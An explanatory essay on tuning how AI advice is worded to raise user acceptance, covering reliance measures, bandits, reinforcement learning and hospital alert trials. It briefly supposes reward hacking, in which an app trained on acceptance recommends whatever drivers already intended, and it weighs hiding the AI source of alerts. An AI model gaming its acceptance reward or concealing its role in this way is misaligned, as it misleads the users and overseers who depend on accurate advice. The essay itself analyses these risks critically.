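# Adapting how AI presents its advice to what users accept

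## How acceptance is measured and how a system learns from it

An AI system can present the same recommendation bluntly or tentatively, at length or briefly, with reasons or without. People follow some versions more often than others, so developers and researchers can prepare several, record which one users follow most, and keep it. Some run this test once, while others use an algorithm that keeps adjusting the presentation for as long as people use the system. Websites have chosen headlines and page layouts this way for years by counting clicks, and developers now use the same method in hospital software, coding assistants and chatbots. A system can easily record whether someone followed its advice, but it often cannot record whether the advice was good. A presentation that makes people follow good advice more often may also increase how often they follow bad advice.

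A navigation app, for example, might advise drivers to leave the motorway at the next exit. It can word this confidently, "Leave at the next exit. You will save 12 minutes," or tentatively, "The next exit looks faster, by roughly 12 minutes." The route is the same in both. A driver who takes the exit has accepted the advice, whether or not the exit turns out to be faster.

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, so higher acceptance under the confident wording does not by itself show that drivers trust the app more. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats Lee and See's definition, which most of this literature uses. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the driver's choices follow the advice. A driver who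 thinks little of the app but has never been in the area before may rely on it completely.

Whether reliance is good depends on the advice. If a navigation app tells a driver to leave the motorway, the driver over-relies by taking the exit when the motorway is faster and under-relies by staying on when the exit is faster. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. They favour a stricter definition, which also requires discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The stricter definition has a point, because a driver who always obeys the app without judging its advice will never under-rely and, if the app is usually right, will seldom over-rely.

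There is little doubt that presentation can change how much people rely on AI advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbots' answers, brings together controlled experiments showing that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on an answer, that citations can raise trust even when the sources support the answer weakly, and that explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions that people and AI reach together. Measuring whether people make better decisions as a result takes more care.

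### Deciding twice

In the standard experiment, a participant first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Psychologists studied advice between people this way long before AI, with a "judge" who decides and an "advisor" who recommends. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some form of this two-step design.

Researchers record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice so that they can separate influence from coincidence. A driver who had already planned to take the exit an app recommends agrees with the app without relying on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that only count agreement for this reason in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Many researchers therefore report the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the one the AI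 recommended. But a high switch fraction doesn't prove good judgement, since people may be switching to wrong answers.

Two more informative measures cover only the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which someone who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is the share in which someone who began with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) applied both measures to 223 dermatologists, who classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI system's advice. The dermatologists kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases, or 86%, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right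 one in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Measuring only how rarely wrong advice misled them would have missed that they ignored most of the advice that could have corrected their mistakes.

Asking people for a first answer before showing them advice may change how they respond to it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* raises the possibility that people who have just committed to an answer judge the advice against their own performance, which they might not do if they had seen the advice from the start. Most real systems show their advice straight away, which is a reason for some caution in applying laboratory results to them.

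When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved as well as whether they moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* illustrates the weight of advice with flight distances. A participant guesses that Paris and Amsterdam are 400 km apart, sees advice of 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is then (450 − 400) / (500 − 400), or 0.5. Someone who stays at 400 scores 0, and someone who adopts 500 scores 1.

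The formula divides the change in a participant's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, so it gives no weight when the first estimate already equals the advice. If the first estimate is 400 km and the advice is 500 km, a participant who overshoots to 520 km has a weight of 1.2. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that overshooting occurred in about 6% of cases in earlier work, and follows the common practice of cutting such values to 1. A participant who moves away from the advice, to 380 km, has a weight of −0.2. Many studies use the absolute size of both differences, which turns this into +0.2, the same weight as a small move towards the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* avoided this by removing every final estimate that fell outside the range between the first estimate and the advice, about 3% of 792 cases. It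 also dropped 16 trials in which the first estimate and the advice were the same.

An average can hide large differences in how people respond to advice. *In human–machine trust* gives about 0.3 as a typical mean weight. That could describe a group in which everybody moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or one in which three people in ten adopt it outright and the other seven ignore it. A designer would want to treat those two groups differently.

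The weight of advice also does not depend on the true answer. The participant's move from 400 km to 450 km has a weight of 0.5 whatever the real distance is. That move would cut the error from 80 km to 30 km if the real distance were 480 km, but raise it from 10 km to 60 km if the distance were 390 km.

### Following more without judging better

The gap between acceptance and discrimination is easiest to see in a choice between two options, such as exit or motorway. Rejecting wrong advice then means choosing correctly. Let *p* be the share of the AI's advice that is right, and suppose that people follow the same share *f* of the advice whether it is right or wrong. They have no discrimination at all. Their accuracy is

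accuracy = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

where the first term counts right advice that people follow and the second counts wrong advice that they reject. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time. If people follow 60% of its advice, they choose correctly in 0.45 + 0.10 = 55% of cases. A new display that lifts the rate to 80% lifts accuracy to 0.60 + 0.05 = 65%. That looks like a triumph for the display, although nobody has become any better at spotting errors. Now give the same people the same displays and an AI that is right 40% of the time. The rise from 60% to 80% lowers their accuracy from 48% to 44%. With an AI that is right exactly half the time, the display makes no difference.

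A rise in accuracy does not show that people have learned to use advice well. People who follow all of the AI's advice score exactly as well as the AI. To do better, they must override some of its errors while keeping most of its right answers.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this invented case. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical specifications and the AI's verdict. The verdict was on screen from the start, so this was a one-step design. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

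Each participant saw one of four displays, with 60 people per display. The first gave only the AI's overall verdict. The second added the model's verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The third gave the overall verdict with a written explanation. The fourth gave all three verdicts, each with a written explanation. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all decisions.

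| Display | Followed right advice | Rejected right advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

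Mishra and colleagues count correct decisions as appropriate reliance, and these rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. Almost all of the rise came from people agreeing with the AI more. The share of right advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. For every point gained on right advice, they lost 0.88 of a point on wrong advice. They would have lost a full point if they had simply agreed more with all advice equally, with no change in judgement. Correct decisions still rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

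The data supported only one of the four hypotheses that Mishra and colleagues registered in advance, which was that explanations would raise the share of correct decisions. They raised it by about 2.9 percentage points (one-sided p = .025), a result that would barely meet the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Separate verdicts raised the share by 2.2 points, which was not significant (p = .074). Neither of the predicted interactions appeared. Separate verdicts did not help reliably more when they came with explanations, and they did not help more when photographs and specifications conflicted. In an additional check with one accuracy score per participant, the fullest display beat the plainest by 5.1 points (p = .011). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of about 3.7 points, so it could have missed smaller effects.

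Splitting the results by whether the AI was right is more informative than the totals alone. Separate verdicts made participants follow right advice more often (69.8% to 74.7%, p = .004) but catch wrong advice less often (41.9% to 35.8%, p = .040). Explanations also made them follow right advice more often (69.9% to 74.6%, p = .007). The share of wrong advice they caught fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change well within chance. This is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect on following advice did not differ detectably between the two.

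Mishra and colleagues arranged the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its photograph and specification verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore carried no information about whether the AI was right, and because both verdicts came from the same underlying model, it was not much like a second opinion. Participants treated it as confirmation anyway. When they could see that the verdicts agreed, the share of right advice they followed rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of errors they caught fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing the verdicts disagree changed almost nothing.

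The gain depended on the AI being fairly good. If participants had followed and rejected advice at the same rates but the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the fullest display would have lowered their accuracy from about 53% to about 52%. At those rates, the display improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 47% of the time. Even the best group in the study, at 66.9% correct, did worse than it would have done by following the AI's advice on every listing.

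### What people report about their trust

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how far questionnaires, which are cheap to run, can stand in for measures of behaviour. In a fact-checking experiment, 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score, and two evidence documents they could open. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, a second got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group got neither. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Participants said the evidence mattered most.

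Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after the task. Trust correlated with following the AI at r = .425, so it accounted for about 18% (r squared) of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Participants who reported more trust drew on the AI's explanations somewhat more often (r = .26) and on the underlying evidence somewhat less (r = −.29). Because the questionnaire came last, some participants may have inferred their trust from what they had just done, in which case even 18% could overstate how much trust influenced whether they followed the AI.

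Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation overall but negative correlations within each of the three groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). This is possible only if the groups differ greatly on both measures, yet the same paper found no significant difference between them in trust or in reliance. The two results cannot both be right as printed, and the most likely explanation is a reversed scale or a sign error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, repeats both sets of numbers. It also relabels the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance" because the questions ask about people's willingness to rely on the system. If that is right, the questionnaire should have correlated with behaviour more strongly than general trust does, but the correlation was still weak.

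Other experiments also found little connection between reported trust and reliance on advice, and that agreement matters more than the exact value of r. Among the dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues studied, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in the weight of advice. Doctors with more trust accepted right advice more readily but resisted wrong advice less, an effect rather like that of the displays in the used-car experiment. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence* describes an automated aid that became more reliable over the session for one group and less reliable for another. People's dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but their reported trust did not change. *In human–machine trust* also mentions studies that found a strong relationship between trust and dependence, so the link varies between settings and a designer cannot assume it.

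All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation has no single moment of decision. Someone may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its conclusion, or keep half of a paragraph it wrote. Early suggestions may also shape later questions without the user explicitly accepting anything. Much personal advice has no agreed right answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version, and following up with people days or weeks later to find out whether they achieved what they wanted, though both are harder than counting clicks.

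### Three ways to learn from acceptance

A system that learns from acceptance needs its users' behaviour expressed as a number, called the reward. For the navigation app, the obvious choice is 1 when the driver takes the exit and 0 otherwise. A developer can use the rewards in several ways, which differ in how much they automate.

The simplest method is an A/B test. The app randomly assigns each driver to the confident or the tentative wording and keeps the split fixed. Once enough drivers have taken part, the developer compares acceptance rates. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because, on average, the two groups differ only in the wording they saw. Suppose 12 of 20 drivers (60%) accept the advice in the confident wording and 9 of 20 (45%) accept it in the tentative one. Acting on this 15-point difference would be rash because its standard error is about 16 points, so the data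 are compatible with no difference and even with a lead for the tentative wording. To detect a true difference of this size with 80% probability, the developer would need roughly 170 drivers for each wording, and half of all drivers would see the less successful wording until the test ended.

A bandit algorithm shifts traffic toward the better-performing version while the test is still running, so fewer users see the worse one. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and refers to a gambler who faces several machines that look the same but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model. In each round, the algorithm picks one option, called an "arm", and observes the reward for that arm only. It therefore has to explore, by trying arms it knows little about, and exploit, by choosing the arm that has done best so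 far. Exploring lowers the reward in the short run, but an algorithm that never explores may settle on a worse arm for good.

Thompson sampling is one of the oldest solutions, and it can be worked by hand for the two wordings. For each wording, the algorithm keeps a probability curve over its possible acceptance rates. Before any data, it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The standard curve is the beta distribution, whose two parameters are the number of acceptances plus one and refusals plus one. The confident wording, with 12 acceptances and 8 refusals, gets Beta(13, 9), which has a mean of 13/22, or 59.1%. The tentative wording, with 9 acceptances and 11 refusals, gets Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 10/22, or 45.5%.

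For the next driver, the algorithm draws one random number from each curve and displays the wording with the higher number. If it draws 0.62 for the confident wording and 0.41 for the tentative one, it displays the confident wording. If the driver then takes the exit, the confident wording's curve becomes Beta(14, 9) and its mean rises to 60.9%. If the driver stays on the motorway, the curve becomes Beta(13, 10) and its mean falls to 56.5%. The tentative wording's curve doesn't change in either case. For the driver after that, the draws might be 0.48 for the confident wording and 0.53 for the tentative one, so the algorithm would display the tentative wording.

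With counts of 12 out of 20 for the confident wording and 9 out of 20 for the tentative one, the confident wording wins about 82% of draws. The tentative wording still appears for nearly one driver in five, which is sensible because results from 40 drivers are weak evidence. If the counts were 120 and 90 out of 200, the curves would be much narrower and the confident wording would win about 99.9% of draws. The system explores less as evidence builds up, so nobody has to choose an end date for the test.

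In the basic model, each arm's reward rate stays fixed. But drivers may well tire of a confident wording after it has misled them a few times, and the algorithm would then give old data too much weight. Slivkins also describes contextual bandits, in which the algorithm first observes something about the user, such as location or device, and learns which arm suits each context. Such an app might end up using the confident wording for drivers in an unfamiliar city and the tentative one for commuters. Two people who asked the same question would then get the same answer worded differently, without knowing it.

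None of these methods measures whether the exit was faster. Suppose the app is right 75% of the time, and drivers who see the confident wording follow 60% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. By the formula above, they choose the faster route 55% of the time. Suppose the tentative wording makes drivers look at the traffic first, so that they follow 55% of the right advice and only 15% of the wrong advice. Overall acceptance then falls to 45%, but drivers choose the faster route 62.5% of the time. These acceptance rates match those in the worked example, so a bandit that works perfectly will phase out the tentative wording even though it leads to better decisions.

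The problem comes from the choice of reward, not the algorithm. Slivkins lists typical rewards for different uses of bandits, such as the patient's health outcome for a medical trial and, for a recommender system, 1 if the user follows the recommendation. A navigation company could base the reward on journey times instead, but it would have to estimate how long the other route would have taken and wait half an hour after the click for the result.

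Reinforcement learning goes further than a bandit because it can account for how an action affects later rewards and, with a language model, can compose new wordings instead of choosing from a list. The model produces some text, the user's response supplies a reward, and training makes that text more likely if the reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. Over many rounds, the model comes to write in whatever manner has been rewarded. Policy-gradient methods, which developers have used to train coding assistants on accepted code, adjust these probabilities directly. Q-learning, which researchers have tried in decision aids, estimates the long-run reward of each possible action and favours the action with the highest estimate.

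Reinforcement learning compares actions with delayed effects by adding up rewards over time, usually giving later ones less weight. If each acceptance is worth 1 and each trip counts for 90% as much as the one before, a pushy message that wins acceptance once but puts the driver off for the next two trips scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. A milder message that the driver ignores today but that keeps the next two acceptances scores 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A simple bandit, which counts only the immediate response, would favour the pushy message, while reinforcement learning would favour the milder one. Counting later rewards can therefore discourage some of the cruder ways of winning acceptance.

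A system trained to maximise acceptance has more ways to do so when it can choose from more actions. Some may be reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, if training could alter a navigation app's recommendations as well as their wording, the app might come to recommend whatever route each driver was about to take anyway. Acceptance would be close to 100%, but no journey would be shorter. If drivers in a two-step experiment named their route before seeing the advice, the switch fraction (the share who changed to the advised route) would be close to zero.

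## Health advice: hospital alerts and activity messages

The best argument for pursuing acceptance comes from medicine, where sound advice does no good if the doctor ignores it. When a hospital knows that a patient should have a vaccine, it helps the patient by presenting the reminder in a way that gets a nurse to act on it. Hospitals deliver much of their advice through alerts in the electronic health record, the software staff use to write notes and order drugs. Staff see so many alerts that they start dismissing them unread, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that clinicians may ignore 70% or more of alerts. At NYU Langone Health in New York, where the researchers worked, the number of different alerts had grown from 13 to 117 in five years.

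Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. In the original version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and rated the feedback better than neutral in 85 of them and harmful in none. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the reviewers saw many cases where clinicians had not acted on correct, practical feedback. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Clinicians now see a green tick, a yellow bell they may open, or a red pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing.

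Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the rebuilt tool. Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, ran the study together. Independent physicians who read the visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The difference grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

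This is good evidence that uptake matters, though weaker than it looks. Penda was still adjusting the tool during the early months, so encouragement may not explain all of the later improvement. The physicians judged written records, and the tool also prompts clinicians to document more, so some of the gain may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, which was not a significant difference.

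Penda also changed the advice itself so that clinicians would use it more. Early versions showed too many red alerts for incomplete patient histories. The missing items were reasonable to ask about, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It also preferred a fast model to a slower reasoning model, because feedback is awkward to act on once the clinician has explained the plan to the patient. Penda probably gave up some quality in both cases to get more of the advice used, and both choices seem sensible.

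### Testing alerts at NYU Langone

The NYU Langone team wanted to find out by experiment which versions of an alert worked. One of their alerts reminded nurses to order a flu vaccine for eligible inpatients. It appeared whenever a nurse filed answers to the flu screening questions and kept appearing until someone ordered the vaccine or the patient stopped being eligible. Nurses accepted the alert 2% of the time.

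That low figure mostly reflects repetition. The alert fired about 23 times per patient per day, and one order was enough to stop it. If a nurse ordered the vaccine on the fiftieth alert, the acceptance rate would be 2% even though the vaccine had been ordered. During the first test, vaccination compliance at discharge was 90.8%.

In interviews, nurses often said that they thought ordering the vaccine was outside their role. So the team wrote a version of the alert stating that nurses could order it without a doctor's signature, and tested it in a five-week randomised trial. The alert fired 23.6 times per patient per day with the old text (2,025 patients) and 23.1 times with the new text (2,039 patients), a difference consistent with chance (p = .521). Because the software randomised patients rather than nurses, the same nurse probably saw both versions, sometimes on the same day. Nurses who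 learned the rule from the new text could have applied it when they saw the old text, which would have reduced the measured difference between the two.

After this failure, the team examined how the alert worked and found that nurses who clicked "dismiss" did not realise it would return the next time they filed their notes. The next version had no dismiss button, and clicking "accept" placed the vaccine order automatically. Alerts fell to 8.4 per patient per day. A later version did not appear in units where it made little sense, such as the recovery area after surgery, and let nurses silence it temporarily if they gave a reason. Alerts then fell to 7.3 per patient per day.

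Austrian and colleagues did not randomise these later changes because they thought the fixes were so clearly better that it would be wrong to keep half the nurses on the old version. This hardly matters for the number of alerts, since switching an alert off in some units is bound to reduce how often it fires, but it matters more for vaccination. Xie, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write in *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* that alerts fell without lower vaccination order rates. But the original results give compliance at discharge, not orders, and compliance was 87.7% and 89.0% under the two later versions, slightly below the earlier 90.8%. The rounds covered different parts of the flu season, which could easily explain the drop, but the data don't rule out that the redesign reduced vaccination.

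The redesign also meant that a nurse who clicked "accept" just to clear the screen now ordered a vaccine. The risk is small with a flu vaccine for someone already screened as eligible, but would be much larger with a drug that needs careful thought.

The team's other experiment tested an alert that appeared when doctors opened the chart of a smoker who had not had recent counselling. Doctors accepted the alert by documenting counselling, prescribing treatment or referring the patient to a quit line. The team wrote three versions of the text. The financial version stated how much extra revenue counselling could bring in, the evidence-based version presented counselling as part of good care, and the regulatory version presented it as something the institution expected. The team randomised whole practices so that colleagues would see the same text, and ran three rounds of four to five weeks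 each. The table gives the percentage of alerts that doctors accepted.

| Practices | Before the test | Round 1: text only | Round 2: text with images | Round 3: financial text for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 26.5 | 26.8 (financial) | 24.5 (financial) | 23.6 (no image) |
| Group B | 20.5 | 20.8 (evidence-based) | 19.0 (evidence-based) | 18.1 (two images) |
| Group C | 21.3 | 25.5 (regulatory) | 24.4 (regulatory) | 20.2 (no-smoking sign) |

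In round 1, doctors' acceptance was six percentage points higher with the financial text than with the evidence-based text, but the practices that got the financial text had the same lead before the test began. The regulatory text looks more promising, since acceptance rose by about four points when practices started getting it and fell back when the financial text replaced it. After the team allowed for differences between practices, however, no version was significantly better. The odds of acceptance with the financial text were 0.89 times those with the regulatory text (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.67), and the result for the evidence-based text was almost the same.

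Those intervals are wide enough to include a substantial advantage for either side. The test was less precise than its tens of thousands of alerts suggest, because doctors in the same practice tend to behave alike. A reorganisation of the clinics during the test also disturbed the randomisation, and no group kept the old text for comparison. Austrian and colleagues suggest that changes in presentation may be too weak to change the habits of trained clinicians. They may be right, but this test could have missed a useful effect.

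Even a clearly higher acceptance rate for the financial text would have been hard to interpret. The text came with tools for documenting and billing the counselling, and the team counted documentation as acceptance, so a higher rate might have meant better billing without more counselling. The team did not report whether any patients stopped smoking.

### Logging alerts without showing them

Laboratory studies ask people to write down a decision before they see advice, to distinguish advice that influenced them from advice they already agreed with. Hospitals can hardly ask doctors to do this before every alert. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, used a silent control arm instead. The software identified when an alert was due in both groups, but in the control group it only logged the alert without showing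 it to clinicians.

Their alert concerned the problem list, the part of a patient's record that lists current illnesses and is often incomplete. The researchers wrote rules that inferred 12 heart, lung and blood conditions from test results, drugs, procedures and diagnosis codes, and the alert suggested adding any that were missing. Four US health systems took part and randomised individual clinicians.

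Clinicians who saw the alert added the missing problem in 63,777 of 288,832 cases, or 22.1%. Clinicians in the silent arm added it in 6,881 of 298,817 cases, or 2.3%. The alert therefore accounted for about 20 of the 22 percentage points. The acceptance rate alone could not have established this effect, because an alert that appeared just as doctors were about to update the list anyway might also have had 22% acceptance without causing any additions.

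At one of the four health systems, Wright and colleagues also compared standard measures of care quality between patients whose alerts had appeared and patients in the silent arm, whose alerts the software had only logged. Among patients with high cholesterol, 37.4% of those whose alerts had appeared and 37.1% of those in the silent arm had the recommended cholesterol test. Among patients with high blood pressure, 62.0% and 62.9%, respectively, had it under control. None of the measures differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

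This result was surprising because earlier observational studies had linked fuller problem lists to better care. In one, heart failure patients were more likely to receive recommended drugs if their list mentioned heart failure. Perhaps careful doctors both keep better lists and prescribe better, so completing other doctors' lists for them changes little. Other possible explanations are that clinicians still left 78% of the missing problems off the list, and that the hospital's other alerts, which might have turned a fuller list into better treatment, also had low acceptance. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the added problems were correct. They had tested their rules beforehand and believe most were, but some of the 63,777 acceptances may have recorded an illness the patient did not have.

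### Messages about exercise

The hospital teams compared a few fixed versions, but software can also choose and write a new message for each person every day. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) used a contextual bandit, which learns which option suits which circumstances, to choose one of four types of message. A message could prompt people to review their own recent activity, compare them with others, describe the benefits of exercise, or describe the downsides of inactivity. A language model then wrote the text.

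The study lasted 30 days. Of 93 people who enrolled, 54 took an active part. Each day they rated their confidence about exercising, their openness to joining others, and whether they were more focused on achieving gains or avoiding losses. They also wrote a few lines about their day. The software then picked one of five delivery methods at random, so the same person received messages from different methods on different days. Participants rated each message from 1 to 5.

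| How the type was chosen | Text | Messages rated | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Fixed template | 181 | 2.62 |
| By the bandit | Fixed template | 191 | 2.76 |
| By the language model | Language model | 188 | 3.79 |
| By the language model, with up to ten days of history | Language model | 198 | 3.89 |
| By the bandit | Language model | 183 | 3.79 |

The language model's text raised ratings by about a point, while the bandit made no detectable difference. The bandit did about as well as random choice when the messages were fixed templates, and about as well as letting the language model choose when the text was generated. This is weak evidence against bandits, which usually need far more data than 54 people can supply in a month. Song and colleagues still see a practical advantage in combining the two, because developers can inspect the bandit's rule for choosing a message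 type and the language model needs a shorter prompt.

They also warn that the gain from the language model may not come from personalisation. The generated messages were noticeably longer than the short templates, and participants may have taken length and detail as signs that someone had written the message for them. A fairer test would have matched the lengths or included long messages that were not personal.

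Song and colleagues measured acceptance by how appropriate, relatable or useful participants found a message, not by whether they followed its advice. The bandit learned from those ratings. Messages about the downsides of inactivity had the lowest mean rating, 2.93, and messages about the benefits of exercise had the highest, 3.74. A bandit trained on ratings would gradually stop sending the unpleasant messages, even if they got more people to exercise. The study did not report step counts, so it doesn't show whether those messages made participants more active.

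The limited evidence on longer-term effects is not encouraging. Only 28 participants completed matching surveys about their motivation at the start and end. They reported less guilt about not exercising and agreed somewhat more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was significant after correction for the number of questions, and the final survey came during exams, so the results don't show that the messages caused the changes. HeartSteps, an earlier trial that Song and colleagues describe, did measure steps. Its prompts increased step counts immediately, but the effect faded over time.

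### Leaving out the AI

Developers can also change what they tell users about the source of the advice. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) showed three pairs of mock alerts to 11 clinicians, six of them nurses, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The alerts recommended switching a patient with an infection from normal saline (a plain salt solution) to a balanced crystalloid (a fluid with a mix of salts closer to that of blood).

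Ten of the 11 preferred an alert with accept and reject buttons to one that changed the order automatically and left them to cancel it. The automatic version is similar to the NYU Langone flu alert, which also places orders automatically. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the research. Eight preferred an alert that gave the recommendation without mentioning AI. One intensive care doctor who does AI research said, "People are just getting burnt out by the term."

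These preferences come from a very small group responding to mock-ups. The mock-ups in each pair differed in several ways at once, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. Darla and colleagues point out that the design clinicians like best may not be the one that works best. An optional alert is pleasant to receive, but clinicians can easily miss it. The study gives no evidence that clinicians would follow the unlabelled alert more often.

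The mock-ups came from a real alert in the PRECISE trial, which Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Development to implementation to evaluation*. The trial's algorithm compares a patient's temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood pressure readings with the typical values for four groups of patients, then assigns the patient to the closest group. If the patient falls into Group D and is in the intervention arm, a clinician who orders saline sees a message that the patient "has been identified as having a potential mortality benefit" from balanced fluids. The message names the trial and a doctor to contact, but doesn't mention the algorithm. It appeared 1,378 times, and clinicians cancelled or dismissed it 26.3% of the time. The trial had no version that mentioned the algorithm for comparison.

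There is a reasonable case for leaving out the "AI" label. If clinicians are tired of the term, some will reject a good recommendation because of it, and they can't judge from the label alone whether the advice suits this patient. Hospital alerts don't usually include an explanation of how their rules were derived. The temptation to omit the label is also greatest in the care of critically ill patients, where this alert appears. In a survey of 57 clinicians by Darla and colleagues, 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable patients but only 44% for critically ill ones.

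But clinicians can use information about the source to catch mistakes. Morrison and colleagues tested the algorithm before the trial and found that in 4 of 25 cases the software had filled in missing vital signs with zeros and classified the patients anyway. They fixed that, but the system still accepts a mistyped reading as long as it is a number. One emergency doctor told Darla and colleagues that recorded vital signs contain "a lot of garbage". A doctor who knows that the recommendation rests on five vital signs can check them for obvious errors, but one who reads only that the patient "has been identified" has little reason to look. Hiding the source could raise acceptance while making clinicians worse at telling right advice from wrong.

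Keeping the word "AI" out of the headline seems defensible if the alert states what data the recommendation uses and links to an account of the algorithm. Concealing the algorithm to get more acceptances does not seem defensible, even if it works, because some of those acceptances would come from clinicians who would otherwise have checked the recommendation. It would also go against the wishes of the clinicians surveyed, all 57 of whom rated transparency as important or very important. Darla and colleagues say that clinicians and patients may reasonably expect to know when a recommendation comes from AI, and that the preference needs further study before anyone designs alerts around it.

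### When the advice is wrong for some patients

The hospital does not yet know whether the advice in PRECISE is right, and the trial is meant to find out. The case for seeking acceptance assumes that it already knows. *Balanced crystalloids versus saline for critically ill patients*, an overview of systematic reviews, lists nine reviews that looked at deaths among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Four found a significant benefit from balanced fluids. The idea that Group D benefits most comes from secondary analyses of earlier data. A high acceptance rate would not make the recommendation more likely to be true, but the researchers have a good reason to want clinicians to follow the alert, since a trial in which everyone ignored it could not show whether the fluids help.

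Even an accurate alert may not lead to better treatment. Several hospitals use software that warns doctors when blood tests suggest sudden kidney damage. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Doctors who received alerts called in kidney specialists more often, used more dialysis and gave patients fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. Kidney damage was less likely to progress, but patients were no less likely to die. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* describes a 2021 trial in which death rates at non-teaching hospitals were higher with alerts than with usual care.

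Advice is harder to present when it is right for most patients but wrong for a few. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a new version of an alert against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic, a combination that can be dangerous. The new version blocked the order almost completely. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board stopped the study after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it.

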